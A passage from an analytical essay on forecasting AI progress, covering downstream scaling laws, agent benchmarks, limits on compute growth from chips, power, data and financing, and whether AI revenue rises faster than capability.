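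The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and does not estimate the share of all abilities that are predictable. A sudden rise can follow a regular S-curve, but a developer that has seen only the flat part cannot tell when the rise will come. Some irregularities came from study design. When the researchers compared ten tasks with results from a second project, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ seemed to have no trend in that project, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The paper limits its conclusion to current practice and allows that better methods might overcome the problem.

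Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the best case for such a method. The team, at Apple, skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

They first adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing. They then fitted the formula to runs of 3e18 to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the scores of larger models on twelve benchmarks, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics. Predicting scores indirectly, through loss or another intermediate measure, was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compound.

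These results make downstream forecasts look much better than the 39% figure suggests, but they cover only a short extrapolation. The largest model used 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, whereas compute grows about 70-fold between successive GPT models. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the forecasts, like OpenAI's, cover abilities that small models already have.

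Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data do not change. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when their losses are equal, even if their designs differ. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two designs, but the link breaks when the mix of training data changes or when the models come from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.81 when they ranked the models by a combination of measures of how well each one predicted the text of expert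 solutions.

Training after pretraining also changes what a given amount of pretraining compute can achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of them at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period still worked for the next, with at most about 4% of the newer models scoring above them. In mathematics, the best attainable score at the same compute kept rising, so an old curve would have been too low.

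The test is fairly forgiving, because a curve set far too high would also have few models above it. On a stricter measure, the S-curve's error was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and his co-authors also tested each curve only within the range of compute it was fitted to. Their results are therefore evidence that the relationship is stable over time, but not that it holds for larger amounts of compute.

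### Forecasting agents

Agents are harder still to forecast, because their skills depend heavily on RL, which has S-shaped learning curves but no dependable scaling law. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared the test scores of ten base models, which have only been pretrained, with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults. The rank correlation ranged from 0.83 for one coding benchmark to −0.39 for HumanEval. With ten models, the negative figure could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that HumanEval, on which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance so well, predicts how good an agent a base model will become.

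The team, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, did better with a method that starts from a stronger agent's successful attempt at a task:

1. Replay the attempt and run the task's tests after every change to the code.
2. Find the first change that makes the tests pass.
3. Give the base model everything that came before that change, and measure how much probability it assigns to making it.

Ranking the ten base models by this probability gave a correlation of 0.96 with their finished versions' scores. The method helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it predicts only how the models will rank, not what score a given budget will produce. It also needs an agent that can already do the task, so it cannot forecast an ability that no model has yet.

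Scores also vary with the software around the model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports scores from 7% to 38% for six base models on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program. Switching to another program raised Qwen3.5-9B-Base from 22% to 33%, although the two programs ranked the models similarly. A law that related an agent's score to training compute alone would not account for this 11-point difference.

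### Why a date needs more than a law

Suppose a developer had reliable fits for both loss and capability. To predict when a capability will arrive, it would still need to know how fast compute will grow. If L(C) is the loss that compute C yields, g(L) the capability that goes with that loss, and C(t) the compute available at time t, then

K(t) = g(L(C(t))),

and, with algorithms held fixed, the rate of progress is

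dK/dt = g′(L)·L′(C)·C′(t).

A scaling law gives only L′(C), the rate at which loss changes with compute. g′(L) comes from a fit to the particular test, and C′(t) depends on budgets, chips and electricity.

Whitfill and colleagues find that from 2018 to 2025, each doubling of OpenAI's time horizon came with roughly a doubling of its compute for research and training. In their forecast, slower compute growth delays a one-month horizon by four years at 50% success and by seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the time before it falls in the period of slow growth. The forecasts with and without the slowdown assume the same relationship between compute and capability, so the whole delay comes from slower compute growth.

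## How long inputs can keep growing exponentially

A forecast of delay depends on a guess about when compute growth will slow. So far, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI (90% interval 4 to 6), which multiplies it about 3,000-fold every five years. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI noted that even fourfold yearly growth is faster than the peak rates for mobile phones in the 1980s (2 times a year) and genome sequencing after 2008 (3.3 times).

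### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, partly because developers pay for every chip for longer when runs are longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which leaves a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending on chips that run at the same time. The rest of the growth in training compute comes from better performance per dollar. The shares below are shares of the logarithm of that growth.

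| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More money for chips running at once | 2.5 | 57% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.4 | 22% |
| Training compute | 5 | 100% |

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first, because a developer that starts too early gets stuck with old chips and old methods. Epoch puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, and a short calculation gives the same number:

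1. A developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide how many years before it, L, to start training.
2. A longer run collects more compute, in proportion to L.
3. Chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, so starting L years early makes each unit of compute worth g^(−L) as much.
4. The product L·g^(−L) is largest when L = 1/ln(g).
5. With hardware improving 1.35-fold and algorithms threefold a year, g is 4.05 and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

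On current trends, runs reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Compute growth would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x per year, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, so the drop could be larger than the table implies. The limit is also somewhat flexible, because developers can add new chips during a run with extra engineering work.

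### A larger share of the world's chips

The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

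Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at 15–20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies' compute grew fourfold a year and the total kept tripling, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by about mid-2029.

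According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

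### What 77% a year leads to

Most AI data centres belong to a few very large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers. Four of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips). After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), by the end of October their guidance was $720–740 billion, and they had just spent over $210 billion in one quarter, 84% more than a year before.

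The next table extends the 77% growth to 2030. It uses Epoch AI's conversion, in which $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and 3% of US output.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of today's world output | Share of today's US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.3% | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 2% | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 4% | 12% |
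| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 7% | 21% |

Ordinary economic growth changes this only a little. If output rose 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, spending in the last row would be about 6% of world output and 18% of US output. If the four companies' spending kept growing at the same pace for three more years, it would exceed today's US output.

None of the published forecasts comes near this path. The table below lists forecasts from The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.

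| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2027 | Growth on 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Six US cloud companies | over $1 trillion | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion | 50% | – |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related spending | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% | about level in 2028 |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% | – |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | about 40% | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |

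JPMorgan expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centres between 2027 and 2031, equivalent to a flat $1.4 trillion a year. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' spending to fall to 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink by about 10% that year, according to a Chinese news report, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文馨, 2026).

Analysts have a poor record of forecasting AI capital spending, though. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Since they were that far off within a single year, their forecasts for 2029 aren't reliable, and the case for a plateau has to rest on the limits themselves.

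### Chips and memory

Epoch's study of physical limits found that training runs of up to 2e29 FLOP looked feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the main obstacles, according to The Decoder. The largest run that Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. Training compute would grow by the remaining factor of 400 in under four years if it increased 5 times a year, and in almost five years at 3.6 times a year. Physical limits would therefore allow roughly the present trend until 2029 or 2030, but not for long afterwards. Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025, so larger runs than Grok 4's may already have taken place.

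In the short run, memory is the scarce part. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names packaging and HBM, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks of 2025. In December 2026 a Moody's analyst told reporters that SK hynix and Samsung had been unable all year to supply as much memory as the cloud companies wanted, and that those companies would otherwise have invested more. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* also cites Moody's, reporting that customers have reserved nearly all AI memory for 2027 and 2028.

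Scarcity also raises prices, so spending grows faster than the compute it buys. The research firm Gartner expects no real relief from high memory prices before late 2027, and one of its analysts thinks high prices could last into 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. The cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. If prices stay high, developers can't count on the recent 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar continuing.

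Shortages have slowed the build-out but not stopped it. The total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Manufacturers can build more memory plants, so the limit on memory is mainly how quickly supply can respond to demand.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the electricity use of the world's AI chips in the tens of gigawatts (GW) in July 2026, about as much as New York State. If the figure is 30 GW and doubles every year, roughly as fast as the power needs of leading AI clusters have grown, it would reach 480 GW in 2030. That is nearly as much as the United States now uses on average (about 500 GW) and about a seventh of what the world uses (about 3,500 GW).

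JPMorgan forecasts far less, with 151 GW of new data-centre capacity from 2027 to 2031. Adding that to the same 30 GW would mean growth of about 43% a year.

A single training run needs much less power. Epoch AI, in a white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. In April 2025, Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest sites in 2026 are close to 1 GW, so doubling every year would take them to about 16 GW in 2030, the top of Epoch's range.

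The US can generate that much electricity, but connecting a site to the grid takes time. Moody's analysts warn that this can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, and several US projects are building their own power plants instead. Local politics may add to the delays. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* mentions concern that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections will bring tighter regulation of data centres, although Goldman Sachs sees only a limited risk to investment.

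Construction plans point to somewhat slower growth. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could lead in early 2028 should be under way by now. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To stay on that trend, the record would have to rise from the current 1.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) to about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch expects the largest site by then, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 GW, and plans a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its growth will have slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Training a model across several sites can provide more computing capacity than any one site has, but it doesn't increase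 the total capacity available.

### Text

Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model's training text should grow with the square root of its compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year. Epoch estimates that data would permit runs of at least 6e28 FLOP by 2030. That is 120 times the compute of Grok 4, an increase that takes three years at the current pace. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

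The supply of text limits scaling less strictly than electricity does, because RL needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs new prose, and developers can repeat good text or have models write more. It is unclear how well these substitutes would work at a hundred times today's scale. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that current reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. If so, running out of natural text would matter a good deal.

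The post also claims that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050 if funding stops rising. Epoch's figures support this. A 3,000-fold increase takes five years if compute grows fivefold each year, but about twenty if it grows only because chips improve by 49% a year.

### Who pays

Until 2026 the cloud companies could pay for their data centres from their own earnings. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch's estimate that capital spending by five of these companies was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before investment) was growing about 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

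It did so roughly on schedule. Moody's said in December that spending at six companies had exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time. The six had brought in nearly $650 billion over the previous twelve months. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) fell by 70% in a year at the big four and was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

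The growth rates suggest a rough ceiling. If the $650 billion grew by 23% a year, it would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2030. That would cover the consensus forecast of $1.2 trillion, but on the 77% path the companies would need to raise more than $5 trillion from outsiders that year. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and considers debt markets close to capacity at that scale.

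Shareholders have started to object to the spending. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that the businesses paying for the build-out are also growing more slowly, with Alphabet's search advertising growing at its slowest rate in five quarters.

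Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is nonetheless unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres, nearly $50 billion in total. They agreed largely because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deal, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5%.

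This is good evidence for 2026 and 2027 but weaker evidence for a build-out ten times the size, because the arrangement needs a guarantor much stronger than the borrower, and Google is now spending more cash than it takes in. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the developers and their guarantors would suffer at the same time.

Spending looks unlikely to drop sharply in 2027, since companies have already committed much of it. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Financial limits are more likely to constrain growth from 2028, depending on how fast AI revenue grows.

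### What remains when spending levels off

The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped rising. If the amount of compute companies buy had been growing 2.5-fold each year, and their budgets then froze while chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, assuming no chips wore out. Annual growth would then approach 1.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" if frontier compute growth slows around 2029.

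Better algorithms would sustain some progress even if compute stopped growing. Compute now grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so efficiency gains alone would sustain ln 3/ln 12, or 44%, of today's pace. If spending stayed level but chips kept improving, the figure would be 60%.

Both figures are too high if algorithmic research also needs growing compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where algorithmic progress and compute growth slow in proportion. The lower half of the table applies that rule, starting from today's fourfold and threefold rates.

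| Scenario | Physical compute, yearly | Efficiency, yearly | Pace of progress compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's trend | 4 times | 3 times | 100% |
| **Efficiency independent of compute** | | | |
| Compute doubles each year | 2 times | 3 times | 72% |
| Spending level, chips improve | 1.5 times | 3 times | 60% |
| Compute level | none | 3 times | 44% |
| **Efficiency slows with compute** | | | |
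| Compute doubles each year | 2 times | 1.7 times | 50% |
| Spending level, chips improve | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 29% |
| Compute level | none | slows towards none | falls towards 0% |

Even in the last row, progress slows gradually. With fixed compute for experiments, each discovery makes the next one harder, so the rate of improvement falls each year. If β, the model's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, equals 1, five years of fixed compute would improve efficiency about 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold at today's rate of improvement.

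The table may also understate progress, because the model leaves out researchers' labour, which could keep growing after compute levels off. When Whitfill and colleagues add labour in an appendix, the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on a weighted average of growth in compute and labour. AI systems might supply much of that labour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once the best time horizons reached tens of hours, a threshold that now looks close. But AI systems doing research would need the same scarce chips, both to run and to test their ideas.

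Time horizons have roughly doubled with each doubling of OpenAI's compute. If the company's spending levelled off and its compute grew only as fast as performance per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years, the model predicts that its time horizon would double about every 20 months instead of every seven.

The delay to a given milestone depends on when the slowdown comes. Whitfill and his co-authors found a four-year delay for one-month tasks by assuming the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Horizons have since grown faster. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is less than four doublings short of one month. Horizons would reach one month by about spring 2028 if they doubled every seven months, or by about spring 2027 at the recent pace of three and a half months. Both dates come before a plateau in 2028 could have much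 effect on training, so the four-year delay now looks too long for that milestone. The full slowdown would still delay longer horizons.

### Opposed expectations and the record of 2026

Ord expects scaling's contribution to progress to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027. When Ben West asked whether the boost would halve with every generation, Ord replied that the pattern was harder to describe, because pretraining, RL and inference each have their own dynamics and new ideas might revive any of them. He was also not predicting that AI would advance at half its former speed. In the table above, halving the logarithmic growth of compute means that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. Progress would then run at 72% of today's pace if efficiency is independent of compute and at 50% if it is not. A true plateau in spending would slow progress more than Ord expects.

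Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues instead that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. It lists the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of its own development, which would speed up growth. In May 2026, an Epoch newsletter called the growth of frontier compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two positions are compatible if developers run out of room to scale by about 2030, but the newsletter treats economics as a much tighter constraint than physical limits.

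Capability gains did not slow in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. Time horizons grew faster than METR had extrapolated. With a doubling time of 218 days, they would have taken about two and a half years to rise from o1's 39 minutes to 12 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 14 months after o1's release.

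These results are evidence against the view that scaling would have failed by now, but they are consistent with Ord's view, which allowed for a strong 2026. Ord adds that benchmarks have become less representative since developers turned to RL, so a slowdown might appear first in other kinds of work.

The timing of any slowdown would help distinguish between the explanations. Capital spending will almost certainly rise again in 2027, with forecasts ranging from a 25% increase (the research firm Entext) to a near doubling (JPMorgan). If capabilities slowed markedly that year while compute kept multiplying, the most likely explanation would be Ord's, that each multiple of compute has started to produce smaller gains. If the slowdown began only after spending had levelled off, Ord's explanation would be unnecessary, because logarithmic returns would lead to a slowdown even if every scaling law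 held.

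## Whether economic value rises faster than capability

Spending on compute will level off sooner if it stops paying for itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in February 2025 that this was not about to happen. His blog post *Three Observations* makes these claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
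2. The cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. In his first claim, he agrees with critics that returns are logarithmic, so his case for more investment depends mainly on his third claim, that economic value rises faster than capability. He supports his second claim, about falling prices, with a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he gives no figures for the third.

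### How steeply value has to rise

Let a be capability, C compute and V value. The constant b determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and c determines how steeply value rises with capability.

1. Logarithmic returns mean a = b·ln(C).
2. Suppose value is exponential in capability: V = e^(ca).
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives V = e^(bc·ln C) = C^(bc).
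4. The exponent bc is the elasticity of value with respect to compute, so 1% more compute brings about bc% more value.

Value outgrows compute only if bc is above 1. It is not enough for value to be convex, meaning that each step of capability is worth more than the last. In the table below, each step takes ten times the compute of the one before, and value is convex in every column.

| Step | Compute | Value grows as the square of the step | Value doubles each time | Value rises tenfold each time | Value rises 2-, 10-, then 50-fold |
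|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 9 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 16 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Elasticity | – | falls from 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | rises from 0.3 to 1.7 |

Only the last column is super-exponential. If Altman's claim is literally true and the multiplier keeps growing without limit, value must eventually outgrow compute, but the claim doesn't imply a date. The claim also implies that the measured elasticity will rise over time.

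If the elasticity were above 1, each extra unit of compute would be worth more to developers than the one before. Ord noted in his Forethought essay that this would explain an industry with a few companies that each invest as much as they can.

Investment can also keep growing even if the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is somewhat below 1. Suppose revenue is k·C^0.85, where C is the amount of compute, and a unit of compute costs p. The developer maximizes profit by spending 85% of its revenue on compute. The amount it buys is proportional to (k/p)^(1/0.15), so a 10% fall in price would double it. Altman's conclusion about investment could therefore hold without his third observation, as long as chips or algorithms keep improving.

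### OpenAI's chart of compute and revenue

OpenAI's finance chief published figures that seem to put the elasticity almost exactly at 1. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) compares the company's computing capacity with its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
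| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar describes a flywheel in which compute produces better models, better models bring in more customers, and their payments buy more compute. She believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute in those years.

When Ben West asked Ord about the chart, Ord accepted the numbers but not the explanation. He found the match suspiciously perfect and could not tell which kinds of compute the chart covered. He argued that if compute drove revenue, the exponent relating the two would have to be extremely close to 1 and to have stayed there while the industry moved from pretraining to RL and inference. He could believe this of some physical law, but revenue also depends on how useful people find more intelligence, what competitors do,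 and whether there are new customers left to win.

Ord thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Or the company might set its prices so that revenue keeps up with investment. In either case, ten times the compute in one of those years would not have brought in ten times the revenue.

Growth in the number of customers could also explain the chart. Serving twice as many customers takes about twice as much inference compute, so a company that sells all its capacity at a steady price will earn about the same per gigawatt every year. A hotel chain that doubles its rooms and fills them also doubles its revenue, even if the rooms are no better. The chart is therefore weak evidence about the value of greater capability.

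Compute also grows faster than power in gigawatts, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year would put the elasticity at 0.8.

### Revenue for each step of capability

A better test compares revenue with capability directly. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the leading AI developer's revenue as an exponential function of Epoch's capabilities index (ECI). It reported that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group treats the ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so its model has the same form as the derivation above.

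It puts current progress at 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures. Revenue should therefore grow about tenfold a year. The elasticity is the logarithm of that growth divided by the logarithm of the growth in compute, so it depends on which compute is counted.

- Physical training compute grows about fivefold a year, which gives ln 10/ln 5 = 1.43.
- Effective compute, with algorithms improving threefold a year, grows about 15-fold, which gives ln 10/ln 15 = 0.85.

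The first ratio describes how revenue and compute have grown together, and it includes the gains from better algorithms without counting them as an input. The second estimates what more compute would bring if algorithms stayed as they are. A developer that doubled its compute overnight would also double its effective compute, and its revenue would eventually rise by a factor of 2^0.85, or 1.8. If algorithmic progress stopped while physical compute kept growing fivefold a year, revenue would grow 3.9-fold a year and fall steadily behind compute.

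For an investor, it is more relevant to compare revenue with the cost of training. That cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, so even 3.9-fold annual revenue growth would stay slightly ahead of it as long as chips kept getting cheaper.

All of these elasticities depend on the tenfold figure, which is probably too high for the industry. It matches Anthropic's revenue growth, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. But Anthropic began far behind OpenAI and then overtook it. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, combine the two companies' revenue to remove the effect of customers moving from one to the other. The next table converts their growth rates for the combined revenue into elasticities. Its last row instead compares revenue in the second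 and third quarters of 2026, based on Anthropic's filings and press reports about OpenAI.

| Revenue | Yearly growth | Elasticity, physical compute (5 times a year) | Elasticity, effective compute (15 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's ratio | 10 times | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| Both companies, 2024 | 3.1 times | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Both companies, 2025 | 4.7 times | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Both companies, January to August 2026 | 7.5 times | 1.25 | 0.74 |
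| Both companies, second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.7 times | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Combined revenue outgrew physical compute only in the first part of 2026, and it never outgrew effective compute. Elasticity rose from 2024 to mid-2026, as Altman's claim predicts, but did not keep rising in the latest quarter. Four short periods are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

### New customers, heavier use and lower prices

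Even the lower elasticities are calculated as if capability gains caused all the growth in revenue. You and Bye distinguish progress, which makes models more useful, from diffusion, in which more people adopt what already exists. They expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Suppose that in a year when revenue rose tenfold, diffusion alone would have doubled it. Capability would then account for a fivefold rise, and the elasticities would fall from 1.43 to 1.0 and from 0.85 to 0.59.

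AI Futures Project acknowledges that its fit leaves out other influences, such as profit margins and the share of compute used to serve customers. It estimates current growth at five- to sevenfold a year because it expects Anthropic's growth to slow.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous twelve. Net revenue retention, which measures how spending by existing customers has changed, was about 900%. If both figures were calculated on the same basis, existing customers' spending rose to about nine times the previous year's total, and new customers spent about four times that total. Existing customers would then account for about two-thirds of the increase.

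This does not mean that better models caused two-thirds of it. A company that gives Claude to 50 programmers one year and 500 the next counts as an existing customer, but its extra spending comes mostly from diffusion. The number of customers who paid at least $100,000 in a year also rose about 12-fold, from 950 to 11,900. Some were new customers, and others had previously paid less.

AI use still has plenty of room to spread. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, a tiny sum for companies of this size.

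Falling prices, however, make revenue grow more slowly than use. If the price of a given capability drops tenfold, revenue from it rises only if people use it more than ten times as much. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of token prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose 4.7-fold in 2025, so if prices fell at that rate, the quality-adjusted amount of AI that customers bought would have risen roughly eightfold.

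### Why value could be convex

One possible reason for economic value to rise faster than capability is that a model may be nearly worthless for a job until it passes some threshold. You and Bye describe GPT-3 as a niche product and cite reported OpenAI revenue of $28 million in 2022. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, or $2 billion by Friar's figures. You and Bye suspect that coding agents passed another threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

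In the first of these jumps, revenue rose between 36-fold and 71-fold, which is not obviously more than the increase in compute, since GPT-4 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3. OpenAI's revenue growth then slowed to threefold in 2024, because crossing a threshold raises revenue quickly only until the new customers have arrived. You and Bye think revenue growth from coding agents could slow in the same way. An elasticity estimated over a period that includes a threshold will therefore be too high for the years that follow, unless models cross another threshold soon.

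Thresholds could also matter within a single task. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Poor returns on a log-x chart would then matter little to the buyer, because a thousand failed $100 queries would cost as much and leave the problem unsolved. The post leaves open whether such cases are common.

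Reliability has a similar effect, since small gains in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes. A further reason is that value may jump when AI takes over a whole job instead of part of it. Suppose AI can do a share s of the work k times as fast, and people still do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If the AI's part takes almost no time, only the human part matters.

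| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from human work |

Automating the first half of the job doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation, which raises output from 50 times the original to 100 times. If each equal gain in capability automated an equal share of the job, value would rise slowly for a long time and then very steeply.

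Developers can also sell one model to many people, so a small improvement can be worth a lot in total. Ord pointed out to West that this advantage shrinks as costs shift from training to inference.

### Human bottlenecks and fixed wages

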